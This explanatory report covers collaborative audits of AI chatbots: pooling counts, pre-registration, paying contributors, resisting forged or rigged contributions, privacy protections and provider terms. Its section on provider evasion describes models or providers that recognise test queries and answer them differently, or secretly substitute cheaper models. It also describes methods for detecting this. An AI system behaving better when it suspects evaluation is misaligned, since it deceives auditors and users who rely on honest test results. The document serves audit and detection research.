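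The simplest way to collaborate is to share all queries and answers afterwards. In experiments on three datasets, two auditors who did this with stratified sampling reduced their average error by 17.4% to 24.6%. Doubling the sample would normally reduce it by 29%, but the gain is smaller here because the other auditor balances a different trait. In the example, the second auditor's 100 queries add only about 10 from the small group, bringing the totals to 60 from the small group and 140 from the large one, and the error falls by 23%.

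For the same reason, careful sampling matters less as more auditors join. With 70 auditors who each have 100 queries, if one splits its queries equally between the groups, the total number of queries from the small group rises from about 700 to 740. This improves that auditor's estimate by only about 2%.

Auditors can also coordinate beforehand. De Vos and colleagues had them divide the population into every combination of the traits under audit and send the same number of queries to each combination. Two traits give four combinations, five give 32, and ten give 1,024. With two auditors, this worked about as well as sharing afterwards. With five auditors, the error had either almost stopped falling or begun to rise, most clearly in the largest dataset.

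The combinations differ greatly in size, which causes a problem. Ten auditors with 100 queries each could send about one query per combination. If the largest combination contains 5% of the population, a twentieth of the estimate depends on a single answer, while most of the other queries go to combinations that hardly anyone belongs to. The researchers prove that the error eventually grows without limit if the largest combination always contains at least 1/(2m) of the population, where m is the number of traits. That condition held for every set of traits they tried. It wouldn't hold for independent traits that each split the population in half, since with five such traits the largest of the 32 combinations would contain only 3% of people instead of the required 10%. The theorem therefore matters mainly for traits that split the population unevenly, as most traits that auditors care about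 do.

The researchers advise large volunteer audits to draw queries at random and share everything afterwards. The same answers can then help test several claims, so someone counting invented citations can use answers another contributor collected to count refusals. I expect exceptions where a claim concerns a very small group.

If it makes up 1% of the prompts, 1,400 random queries include only about 14 from it, so the coordinator has to set aside extra batches. The experiments also treated recorded decisions as the system's answers, so the same query always got the same response, whereas a chatbot's response can vary.

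### Adding up counts instead of averaging rates

Contributors can't always draw questions from a common pool. A hospital and an employer may each have realistic questions that they aren't allowed to share. They can still share results, but the form of those results matters.

Averaging contributors' fault rates gives a small sample as much weight as a large one. If one contributor finds 2 faults in 5 answers and another finds 20 in 1,000, their rates are 40% and 2%, which average to 21%. Adding the counts instead gives 22 faults in 1,005 answers, or 2.2%.

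The problem is worse when contributors are measuring a gap between two groups, because they may also have different mixes of the groups. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* measured this with 20 honest auditors, who tested whether one model flagged comments about different groups as toxic at different rates. When the auditors had similar comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14. As their sets of comments diverged, the span grew to 1.81, out of a possible 2. Many auditors got the direction of the gap wrong and could not have detected the error from their own results.

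The remedy is for each contributor to send four counts: the queries about group A and how many of them the model flagged (A and a), and the same for group B (B and b). The coordinator adds them up before dividing:

gap = Σa ÷ ΣA − Σb ÷ ΣB

Pooling the contributors' counts gives exactly what one auditor with all the queries would have found. The pooled result can differ surprisingly from the individual ones. Suppose two contributors count how often a model refuses requests from two groups of users.

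| | Group A refused | Group B refused | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor 1, cooking questions | 18 of 90 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | +10 points |
| Contributor 2, medical questions | 6 of 10 (60%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | +10 points |
| Both together | 24 of 100 (24%) | 46 of 100 (46%) | −22 points |

Both contributors find that the model refuses group A more often, but in their pooled results it refuses group B almost twice as often. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because group B asks mostly medical questions, which the model often refuses regardless of who asks.

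Both answers are valid, but they test different claims. The total shows whether the two groups get refused equally often in practice, provided that the questions together resemble real use. The comparison within each topic shows whether the model treats the same kind of question equally whoever asks it. Contributors should send separate counts for each topic so that the coordinator can do either calculation, and the coordinator should say beforehand which one will decide the result.

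### Fixing the analysis before the answers arrive

A coordinator who chooses the analysis after seeing the data can usually find something that looks like a fault. Ten independent analyses, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To prevent this, the coordinator can register the audit in advance by depositing a dated plan that lists the claim, the definition of a fault, the number of contributors, the statistical test, and the rules for stopping and for discarding data. The prompts can stay sealed until the test ends so that the provider can't prepare for them.

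The rules for discarding data usually get too little attention. Discarding a screenshot from the wrong store is harmless, but when more than half of the submissions are unusable, as in the Instacart study, a coordinator who decides case by case which ones are complete could unintentionally shift the result. The choice of test items matters too. Instacart complained that the investigators had deliberately picked an atypical basket. Drawing the items at random from a published list of common products would have answered that complaint in advance, and prompts for a model audit can be drawn the same way.

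Researchers don't always notice how much depends on such choices. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* re-examined seven of its own claims and assumptions, and only one remained strongly supported. It found every failure in its existing data. Its recommendations include stating the rule for merging results and running alternative analyses instead of asserting that they would agree.

Contributors also have to send in results that show no faults. Someone who has checked 20 answers and found no faults may feel there is nothing to report. In the running example, 67% of contributors will be in this position if the provider's 2% is correct. If half of that group don't reply, the answers that arrive will have a fault rate of 3.0%, so the missing replies alone would produce the discrepancy the audit was meant to detect.

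The coordinator can guard against this by assigning every batch before anyone runs it and keeping a list of what is missing. Counting each missing batch as 20 clean answers brings the estimate back to 2% in this case. But if the true rate were 3% and a third of contributors had dropped out for unrelated reasons, this correction would also produce 2% and clear a provider who was wrong. Better solutions are software that submits each answer as it comes in, or a supervised session like the video calls Consumer Reports hosted for the grocery study, where the organisers asked volunteers to send in their screenshots at the end of the hour.

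### Who does the work

If an audit leads a provider to fix a fault, all users benefit, including those who did nothing, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. This hardly matters for a test that costs a few cents, but grading takes time. At ten minutes per answer, grading 1,400 answers takes 233 hours, or more than three hours for each of 70 contributors. At $15 an hour, that comes to $3,500. But the EBU and BBC report that journalists could need several hours to check a single response about the news, and their study covered about 2,700 responses.

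The broadcasters were willing to pay for this because they had a stake in the results. Among the responses that cited a participating broadcaster, 15% misrepresented its content through significant inaccuracies. An organisation with such a stake needs little persuading, but its interest also gives readers a reason to examine its grading closely. For the Instacart study, Consumer Reports instead recruited from members who had already taken part in its research, and foundations help to pay for its work on pricing and technology.

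Contributors can also be paid. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University run WeAudit, a platform where ordinary users compare the outputs of AI systems and report harms. The Block Center for Technology and Society's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems* describes plans to borrow from bug bounties, in which companies pay people who find security flaws. The researchers worry that a purely voluntary system would exploit unpaid labour, and they are working on fair rates for people without technical training.

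A bounty is a good way to find new faults, because it rewards people for trying prompts that nobody else has thought of, but it is a bad way to measure how common a known fault is. Someone paid $5 for each invented citation they report has a reason to count doubtful cases, ask about obscure subjects and leave out batches with no faults. To measure a rate, the coordinator should pay the same amount for every completed batch, whatever it contains.

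## False contributions and evasion by the provider

A rival company may submit false results to a joint audit to make a model look bad, and the provider's employees or paid partners may do the same to make it look good. If anyone can join, one person can submit results from as many accounts as they can open, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The provider can also distort an audit without joining it, by behaving well whenever it suspects a test.

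Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, shows how few false contributions may be enough to distort a pooled result. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) comes from researchers who told the site's team in August 2024 that they could identify the anonymous models from their answers with very high accuracy. A voter who can do that can favour one model every time. The site's public file holds nearly two million votes, but in the researchers' simulations 381 rigged votes moved a low-ranked model up four places, according to Khosravi and Huo's *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026).

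### What one false result can do

Products of e-values are especially easy to distort. If contributors send only a final e-value, one invented value of 20 can be enough to reject the provider's claim. A single zero erases everybody's evidence, because the product then stays at zero whatever anyone else reports. Averaging protects against a zero but hardly against a large value, since one claimed e-value of 1,400 among 70 contributors is enough to bring the average to 20.

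Asking contributors for fault counts limits the damage a false report can do. In the running example, where the provider claims a 2% fault rate and the coordinator bets on 3%, a batch of 20 answers can multiply the stake by anything from 0.81 (no faults) to about 3,300 (20 faults). One person who falsely reports 20 faults can therefore decide the verdict. A false report of no faults does less harm. If the true rate is 3%, it cancels the evidence that four or five honest contributors supply on average, so the audit needs more people but can still succeed.

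To prevent that, the coordinator can count any batch with more than three faults as having three. The result is still a valid e-value, because the cap can only lower it. The cap reduces the expected evidence by about 3%, since hardly anybody sees four faults even at a true rate of 3%. One false batch can then multiply the stake by at most 2.84.

With a cap in place, the coordinator can work out how many false batches a verdict can withstand. If up to b batches may be false, the coordinator divides the stake by 2.84ᵇ before comparing it with $20. To withstand five false batches, the stake must reach about $3,700, which takes around 190 honest contributors instead of 70. Each further false batch requires about 24 more honest contributors.

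The cap doesn't suit every audit. It would ruin a test for a fault that badly affects 1% of users, because one contributor who reports five faults is enough to reject the claim in that test. The coordinator can't tell whether such a report is false or real, so somebody has to reproduce the result before the coordinator relies on it.

Khosravi and Huo apply the same idea to leaderboards. For each claim that one model beats another, they calculate how many forged votes the claim would withstand. Their guarantee holds even if the attacker watches the published numbers and casts all the forged votes in one burst. Such a burst defeats older methods that assume a limited share of false records at every step. An altered vote does about twice as much damage as a forged one, because turning a loss into a win both removes a loss and adds a win. If a model wins 60% of its votes, every 100 genuine votes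 eventually let the claim withstand almost 20 more forged votes, or almost 10 more altered ones.

They tested this by replaying attacks on real Chatbot Arena votes. With 400 forged votes for a slightly weaker model, an ordinary confidence interval certified the wrong order every time, and an uncorrected product of bets did so 99% of the time. Their method certified the wrong order in about 1% of replays. Leads between clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, but the lead in the closest pair they tracked withstood only about 200. These figures don't show how many votes were actually forged, so a reader still has to judge whether anyone could have cast 2,000.

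How easily someone can submit many false contributions depends on how hard it is to open accounts. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) suggests requiring verified log-ins and checking for voters whose votes always help the same model, since honest votes on unrelated models should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. A group can still evade that check by dividing the votes among its members, and one person can evade it by manipulating only some of their votes. People can also distort a ranking with honest votes if they mainly ask the kind of question that suits one model. A coordinator can prevent this by assigning prompts at random.

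### Checking contributors against their own past

Some contributors, such as hospitals, have to use their own private questions, so a coordinator can't assign them prompts. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* describes AUDITOPUS, a system published in October 2026 for such contributors. Each auditor sends the model a few hundred private queries per round, over many rounds. After each round, the auditor shares only its running totals with a few other auditors. These totals are the four counts that a coordinator would otherwise add up. Auditors sign their totals and pass on the ones they receive, so each auditor eventually has everyone's totals and can compute the gap between the two groups. The design has no central coordinator that the provider could corrupt.

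Without a defence, a few false contributors can distort an estimate made by adding up auditors' counts. In one experiment, the language model flagged 21% of comments mentioning Christians as toxic and 44% of those mentioning Muslims, a gap of 23 points. The audit treated any gap of up to 5 points as fair. When 20 honest auditors exchanged their totals just once, two false contributors were enough to bring the estimate within the fair range, and a third pushed it past zero. The honest auditors could not detect the false totals, because they never see each other's queries and an honest member may have a set of queries that produces such unusual totals.

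The usual protection against false values is the median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Both assume that honest contributors roughly agree. Suppose five honest contributors, with equal numbers of queries from each group, find gaps of 1, 2, 3, 25 and 29 points. The last two are high because those contributors ask about medicine. The overall gap is 12 points, but the median is only 3, because it discounts the two people who found the problem just as it would discount two liars. In the experiments, the two methods classified one clearly unfair model as fair in 15% and 20% of audits in which nobody lied.

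AUDITOPUS instead compares each contributor's new counts with that contributor's own earlier ones. If the model flagged a share p of the contributor's earlier queries about a group, and now flags s out of m, the deviation in standard deviations is

z = (s − mp) ÷ √(mp(1 − p))

Each auditor computes this for both groups, and makes a similar comparison for how the contributor's queries divide between the groups. The largest of the three deviations, S, capped at 8, sets the weight of the new counts:

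weight = 1 ÷ (1 + S)²

Suppose a contributor who has reported a flag rate of one half for group A now reports 150 flags out of 150. The expected number is 75, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the new count is 12 standard deviations above it and gets the minimum weight of 1/81. An honest contributor's largest deviation is typically about 1.3 standard deviations, which gives a weight of about 0.19, or about 15 times the minimum.

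The check compares each contributor's reports with their own earlier ones. A false contributor who wants the total to look fair has to keep adjusting their counts in response to the honest ones, so their reports become inconsistent. Honest contributors draw from the same set of questions in every round, so their counts stay steady however unusual the set is. Weights never change once assigned, and a contributor's good record doesn't prevent a later report from being discounted if it is inconsistent with that record.

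The researchers tested six unfair decisions by two small open models. They ran audits with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 false ones. The table shows how often the unfair model passed as fair.

| Decision and groups compared | True gap | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse", men and women | 27.2 points | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| "Toxic", Christians and Muslims | 22.8 points | 95% | 42% | 63% | 0% |
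| "Toxic", Christians and Jews | 19.0 points | 99% | 33% | 35% | 0% |
| "Physician", women and men | 14.8 points | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| "Teacher", men and women | 6.3 points | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |
| "Toxic", Black and white people | 6.0 points | 97% | 68% | 80% | 78% |

On both datasets, AUDITOPUS cut the average error in the estimated gap by 78% compared with no defence. It never passed any of the four most unfair decisions, even when 19 of the 39 auditors (49%) were false. The low figure for the median in the first row is misleading, because the false counts mostly made it overstate the gap, which moved its estimate away from the fair range.

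Audits of slightly unfair models are the hardest to protect against false contributors, because a small shift changes the verdict. The model in the last row has a 6.0-point gap, which is one point outside the fair range. Even with no false contributors, AUDITOPUS declared that model fair in half of the audits, because it also down-weights honest people whose counts vary by chance. A coordinator who gets a result this close to the threshold should report it as undecided.

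Every false contributor in the experiments was trying to make an unfair model pass, so the results don't show how well the method protects a fair provider from a rival's false reports. The method also detects inconsistency rather than falsehood, and the researchers acknowledge that consistent false reports can get past checks based on history. They argue that someone who sends such reports can no longer react to the honest counts, but they didn't test this.

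AUDITOPUS also assumes that members are approved in advance and know each other's identities, that false contributors may work with the provider but not with one another, and that the provider answers audit queries like any other traffic. A campaign open to strangers can't rely on the first two assumptions. Volunteers with 20 queries each also don't have a history to check. The auditors in the main experiments sent 300 queries per round for up to 150 rounds. When much larger rounds reduced the audit to about six rounds, AUDITOPUS passed the "teacher" model in 40% of runs, compared with at most 15% with more rounds.

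A coordinator of such volunteers would do better to collect the full answers and have other people rerun a random sample of the batches. If ten of 100 contributors are lying, a sample of 20 batches has about a 90% chance of including at least one of theirs. But even honestly reported answers vary between runs, so rerunning 20 queries can expose only a large exaggeration.

### When the provider recognises the test

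A provider can mislead even honest contributors by answering suspected test queries differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes such a provider with a function q(x), the probability that it sends prompt x to an alternative model instead of the declared one. The function may depend on the prompt's wording and the customer's earlier queries. If q is zero for every test prompt, the testers see only the declared model, however many queries they send.

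The cheapest identity tests are probably the easiest for a provider to recognise, because few customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for a single token, or ask for a random colour 50 times. The rank-based test uses ordinary user questions for this reason. An audit of behaviour can be just as vulnerable, because changing a few answers may be enough to alter the result. With 200 queries from each of two groups, two changed answers can shift the measured gap by a percentage point.

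*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a provider can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the queries before it has to answer any. Volunteers who ask their questions over several days don't give it that advantage. The paper also proposes that auditors compare the answers with what they could reasonably expect from a model doing the task. For example, if several independent studies find that a model invents citations in about 2% of answers, but it invents none in 1,400 audit answers, the coordinator has good reason to suspect that the provider recognised the test.

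Some audits run through an official interface that the provider sets up for them. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if this is the auditor's only source of answers, no test can detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The audit then shows only that the interface complies, and the service that customers use may behave differently. Volunteers with ordinary accounts can supply a second source. To detect the difference between a fault rate of 2% through the interface and 3% through ordinary accounts, with the usual 80% power, the coordinator needs about 3,000 answers from each source. Testing a stated rate takes only 1,400, because only one rate is uncertain.

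A provider can also save money by using a cheaper model for a random part of its traffic, without trying to recognise tests. *API-TAIL* looks for this by scoring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the declared model. Legitimate settings, such as a higher temperature, can make a whole batch more surprising, so the method finds the temperature at which the batch looks typical on average, then counts the answers that still stand out by more than three standard deviations. The alarm threshold is six to nine such answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

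With 10% of 200 requests swapped, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including the rank-based one, detected no substitutions in the main short-answer trials once the researchers had adjusted them to tolerate the same honest settings. More requests usually improve detection. For one close substitute, doubling the number to 400 raised the detection rate from 33% to 62%. Another substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. In longer answers, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even with a quarter of 400 requests swapped.

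Spreading the queries over many people makes a test harder to single out. Seventy accounts that each ask 20 ordinary questions over a week look like customers, while one account that sends 1,400 is easy to notice and ban. However, a provider that wants to cut costs could serve the declared model to the most suspicious-looking 10% of its traffic and still keep most of the savings, so it doesn't need to recognise tests accurately. The audit's queries therefore have to look no more suspicious than average, which is harder than avoiding a ban.

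A public campaign will often fail to hide its test from the provider. Organisers recruit on social media, announce when the test will run, and may post the prompts publicly. The provider's staff can sign up and receive the instructions. Even if they don't, a long prompt that arrives word for word from dozens of unrelated accounts in one afternoon is unusual. The grocery study had everyone do the same thing at the same moment, which is very good at keeping conditions equal but risky against a provider that looks for tests.

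The coordinator can reduce the risk of evasion by keeping the pool of prompts secret and giving each contributor different ones. Half of the group could use a published list while the other half uses unpublished prompts of the same kind. If the published prompts produce clearly fewer faults, the provider may be treating them differently. With fault rates of 2% for published prompts and 3% for unpublished ones, this comparison takes about 3,000 answers per half, or 300 contributors in all. The comparison doesn't help if the provider behaves well towards everyone during the announced week.

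### Checks that need the provider's help

Secrecy matters less if the provider has to commit to its answers before it knows which ones the auditor will check. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the auditor and the provider agree on a large set of inputs, and the provider labels all of them. The auditor then reads a random selection of the answers through a cryptographic method called private information retrieval, which hides the selection from the provider. The provider can't adjust only those answers, so it has to meet the standard across the whole set to be confident of passing. This alone doesn't show that customers use the same model that labelled the set.

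*IMMACULATE* (2026) addresses that second problem. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and verifies whether the provider processed a request with the declared model and numerical precision. The provider supports a form of computation that makes this possible while keeping the model's weights secret. The framework assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. If each check were conclusive, checking 29 random requests would then give a 95% chance of catching the provider. At a cheating rate of 1%, the same chance would require 299 requests.

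Interactive proofs reduce the work needed to check a claim about how often something happens. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) have the model's owner do most of the work and the auditor check a small part of it. Suppose a provider claims that 2% of its model's answers are faulty and publishes its marks for 10,000 answers, marking 200 as faulty. If 300 are actually faulty, at least 100 of the marks (1%) are wrong. An auditor who regrades 300 answers chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong mark.

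By the rule of three, the auditor needs about 3 ÷ g checks, where g is the discrepancy to detect, while an audit without the provider's help needs a number proportional to 1 ÷ g². Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes 300 checks instead of 1,400, and distinguishing 2% from 2.1% takes 3,000 instead of about 123,000. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor can't improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also describe a version in which the provider doesn't have to send every mark. The provider states the total number of faults, then how many are in each half of the list. The auditor picks a half at random and asks for the same breakdown of that half, repeating this until only one answer is left to check.

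The method suits a group because one set of marked answers can serve any number of auditors. If 70 contributors made 20 checks each and only 15 of them were honest, the 300 honest checks would still have a 95% chance of finding a wrong mark. The honest contributors could then show everyone the wrongly marked answer, so nobody would have to take their word for it, and false reports that all is well couldn't undo the discovery.

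The saving is smaller when the questions have to come from real users. The auditor still grades only about 1 ÷ g answers, but it has to collect a number of fresh questions proportional to 1 ÷ g². Couteau and colleagues prove that no conversation with the provider can generally reduce that number. Volunteers could supply the questions. If a public program generates them instead, both sides can recreate the same set from a short random seed, and the auditor needs to produce only the ones it checks.

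The result then applies only to the generated questions. If these differ from real traffic by at most one percentage point in total probability, an overall fault rate is off by at most one point. The bound is far weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up 5% of the generated questions, the same mismatch allows an error of up to 50 points in the group's fault rate. The proof doesn't measure the mismatch, so somebody has to establish separately how realistic the questions are.

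The provider and the auditor also have to grade answers almost identically. For yes-or-no marks, the method works only if the discrepancy to be detected is more than twice the share of answers on which they disagree. To detect a difference of one percentage point, they must therefore agree on more than 99.5% of answers. Couteau and colleagues prove that extra data can't remove this requirement. A program that looks up citations might meet it, but people judging whether an answer is harmful probably wouldn't.

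The provider must commit to the model and the grading rules before anyone knows the questions. Couteau and colleagues suggest choosing the questions with a public random value, such as a later lottery draw, that the provider can't predict or influence. Their guarantee doesn't cover a provider that changes the model after seeing the questions, and any later update requires a new proof. Volunteers could run identity tests from their own accounts to check whether customers are getting the model that passed.

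## Privacy and legal risk for the people who take part

The most reliable way to catch a false contribution is to collect the full conversation and have somebody rerun it. This puts honest contributors' privacy at risk, because a conversation can reveal more about the person than about the model. Testing can also break the provider's rules, and people can lose their accounts as a result.

### What a contribution gives away

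If the coordinator assigns the prompts, the answers reveal very little about the person who collected them. Twenty assigned questions about court cases, for example, show only that this person was testing a chatbot.

Real conversations are much more sensitive. Dai and colleagues suggest that a report might include a chat transcript, the time and place, and, depending on the product, the person's medical history or finances. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week (quoted in Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*). A doctor's or lawyer's chats may also contain details about a patient or client who never agreed to take part.

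Auditors need these conversations because invented ones can mislead. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) examined whether chatbots give different health advice to different people, using made-up users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances. The chatbots gave stable answers to factual questions, which hid a tendency to flatter that emerged only over longer conversations. The researchers also couldn't tell whether location, cookies or earlier chats affected the answers, because the products don't disclose this. A real patient's chatbot account with a year of history would be better evidence, but few patients would want to hand it over.

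The choice of inputs can greatly affect an audit's accuracy. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californian data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then audited it with data from other states. The true gap between men and women in the model's predictions was one percentage point, but the audits were off by about 13 points on average.

The provider already has the conversations, but an audit can show it which users are testing the model. If a coordinator publishes a prompt word for word, the provider can search its logs for the account that sent it, even if the coordinator removes the contributor's name. Complaining through the product also reduces a user's privacy. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company stores a conversation when a user rates an answer in it, and may train on it even if the user has opted out of training.

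### Hiding the conversation, then the count

The simplest protection is for contributors to grade the model's answers to them and send only the count, such as "1 fault in 20". The coordinator still sees who sent each count but doesn't see any conversations, and the test of a 2% fault rate loses no power.

Secure aggregation also hides the individual counts. Each contributor splits their count into random-looking shares and sends each share to a server run by a different organisation. Suppose there are three servers, and everybody ignores the thousands when adding. A contributor who saw two faults picks 417 and 851 at random, then chooses 734 as the third share so that the three add up to 2,002, which counts as 2.

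| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor A, 2 faults | 417 | 851 | 734 | 2 |
| Contributor B, no faults | 120 | 555 | 325 | 0 |
| Contributor C, 1 fault | 903 | 48 | 50 | 1 |
| Server's total | 440 | 454 | 109 | 3 |

Each server publishes only its own total, and the three totals add up to the correct number of faults. A share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999 whatever the contributor saw, so even two servers that compare notes learn nothing about one person's count. All three would have to cooperate to read it. (An audit with 1,400 answers would use a larger limit than 1,000.)

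Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, works this way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used a version of it to collect statistics from phones that warned people about exposure to the virus. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group ran one server, and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other.

Secure aggregation needs no extra contributors in the running example, since the test uses only the total. It can also work for an audit that looks for a few badly affected users. Each contributor submits a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position that matches the number of faults they saw. The totals then show how many people saw no faults, one fault, two faults and so on, which is enough to compute higher criticism. But the coordinator can't identify the person who saw five faults and ask them to run a second batch.

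Totals can still reveal what one person saw if the coordinator publishes them too often. If the total is 31 faults after 70 contributors and 33 after 71, the 71st contributor saw two faults. An audit that updates its e-value after every contributor would therefore undo the protection that totals provide. Updating after every ten people mostly avoids this and keeps the e-value valid, though the audit may stop slightly later.

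### Adding noise to each answer

Randomised response protects even people who don't trust the servers, because they add the noise themselves and nobody else knows their true answer. In the version that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe, each person secretly tosses a biased coin. Depending on the result, they either answer honestly or let a second toss decide the answer. No single answer is reliable, but the coordinator knows the odds of each toss and can use them to correct the overall percentage.

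Local differential privacy measures this protection with a number, ε. It requires that no message be more than e^ε times as probable under one true answer as under another. With k possible answers, a contributor achieves this by sending the true one with probability

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picking one of the others at random. For a yes-or-no question and an ε of 1, that is 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or 73%. An onlooker who gave even odds that a contributor had seen a fault would be 73% sure after a yes.

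In the running example, suppose each contributor says whether they saw at least one fault in 20 answers. The true answer is yes for 33.2% of people if the fault rate is 2%, and for 45.6% if it is 3%. After the noise, the share who report a yes is

0.731 × 0.332 + 0.269 × 0.668 = 0.423 at a 2% fault rate

0.731 × 0.456 + 0.269 × 0.544 = 0.480 at a 3% fault rate

The noise has cut the gap from 12 points to less than 6. A yes now multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.480 ÷ 0.423, or 1.135, and a no multiplies it by 0.520 ÷ 0.577, or 0.901. If the true rate is 3%, each contributor adds on average

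0.480 × ln 1.135 + 0.520 × ln 0.901 ≈ 0.0066

to the log evidence. Reaching ln 20, which is 3.00, therefore takes about 450 contributors, compared with 91 who send the same bit without noise. The number depends heavily on ε.

| ε | Chance that a message is true | Contributors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | about 1,620 |
| 1 | 73% | about 450 |
| 2 | 88% | about 160 |
| 4 | 98% | about 100 |

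Garcia Bourrée and colleagues list 0.01 and 0.1 among the typical values of ε, but note that Apple reports using 4 or 8. An ε of 0.1 would require about 39,000 contributors. An ε of 4 gives contributors little privacy, because a "yes" is 55 times as likely from someone who saw a fault as from someone who didn't.

Few people would mind admitting that they saw an invented citation, so it isn't worth recruiting 360 more contributors to hide their answers. The noise makes more sense if the question is whether a chatbot talked them out of seeing a doctor. Even then, the noise doesn't hide that they took part, and it protects them less with each further question. Ten answers with an ε of 1 each can add up to an ε of 10.

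If contributors are willing to trust the servers, the servers can add noise once, to the total, which distorts the result much less than adding it to each contribution. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 gives the published total an ε of 1, and roughly 100 contributors are then enough.

The provider can also add the noise. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a scheme in which the auditor names a group and a number of records, and the provider runs its model on its own data and releases a noisy or synthetic version of the results. The records are realistic and no volunteer has to reveal anything, but the audit depends on the provider's honesty.

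### Checking results that nobody can see

Privacy protections make errors and fraud harder to find. In the grocery study, organisers could spot the wrong products only because they had screenshots. With secure aggregation, a careless or dishonest contributor could enter 500 instead of 2 before the number is split among the servers, and each server's share would still look normal.

A range proof prevents this. It is a cryptographic proof that a hidden number lies within set limits. For a yes-or-no answer x, the servers can jointly check that

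x × (x − 1) = 0

which is true only if x is 0 or 1, without learning which. Prio includes checks of this kind. They work only if all the servers follow the rules, whereas the contributors' privacy needs just one honest server.

A lie within the limits still passes, so the coordinator should set the upper limit at three, the same cap that reduces the damage from false batches. The proof also can't show that the contributor sent any queries.

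Randomised response makes lying more effective, because liars can skip the coin toss and always report yes. Without noise, about 17 of 91 contributors (19%) would have to lie to make an honest provider's results look like a 3% fault rate. With randomised response at an ε of 1, about 45 of 450 (10%) would be enough. Nobody can identify an individual liar, since an honest person might have sent the same message.

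Spot checks help if contributors can't prepare for them. Along with their count, contributors send a cryptographic fingerprint of their saved answers. The coordinator then asks a random sample of contributors to show those answers to a checker. The fingerprint reveals any later edits, but a contributor could have invented the answers before submitting it, so the checker still has to rerun some of the prompts.

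The people in the sample lose their privacy, but this matters little if they used assigned prompts. A coordinator can therefore run the audit in two parts. In the first, contributors share the model's full answers to assigned prompts. In the second, they send only privacy-protected counts from their own conversations. If the second part finds a much higher fault rate than the first, the cause may be false reports or a fault that the assigned prompts missed, and the coordinator should not combine the two sets of results.

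### What the providers' terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing the company's safeguards. A passage about training rival models permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but the policies don't define where evaluation ends and safety testing begins. Counting invented citations looks like evaluation, while trying to get instructions for a weapon would clearly break the rules. A coordinator who builds a website that passes volunteers' questions to an OpenAI model may need the company's approval, because the policies require it for services that give third parties direct access.

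OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individual users outside Europe also prohibit extracting output automatically, getting around rate limits and sharing an account. Anthropic allows scripts only through an API key or with explicit permission. Its terms also forbid helping others break the rules, which could affect a coordinator who hands out a script for the chat window. Another clause covers conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this clause could apply to someone who publishes a true account of a serious fault, though Anthropic's *Usage Policy* invites users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful answers to the company.

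That policy bans jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) without prior authorisation. It also bans using multiple accounts to send identical or similar inputs, but only if the inputs would break the policy anyway. Seventy volunteers who send the same harmless question therefore seem to be within the rules, as does a person who types 20 ordinary questions into their own account by hand. Tests for rare, dangerous behaviour carry the most risk, because the terms often forbid the prompts most likely to trigger it.

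A platform can stop a study by enforcing its rules, even if nobody sues. Gorijavolu and colleagues ran into rate limits, bot detection and restrictive terms. Using the API would have avoided some of these obstacles but might have missed the personalisation they wanted to study.

Contributors can also lose their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Longpre and colleagues drew partly on informal discussions with other researchers who had done such work, so their report leaves out anyone the rules had already deterred.

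Nobody has published a suspension rate for testers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for all violations in the first half of 2026. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but most banned users didn't appeal, so that rate doesn't show how many bans were mistakes.

Suspensions can also bias an audit. If the provider suspends mainly the people whose prompts look suspicious, the audit loses their batches, which may contain the most faults. Contributors who want to fight a suspension may have to do so individually. OpenAI requires individual arbitration for most disputes, unless a user opts out within 30 days of opening an account. But if at least 25 people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitrator hears the claims in groups of up to 50.

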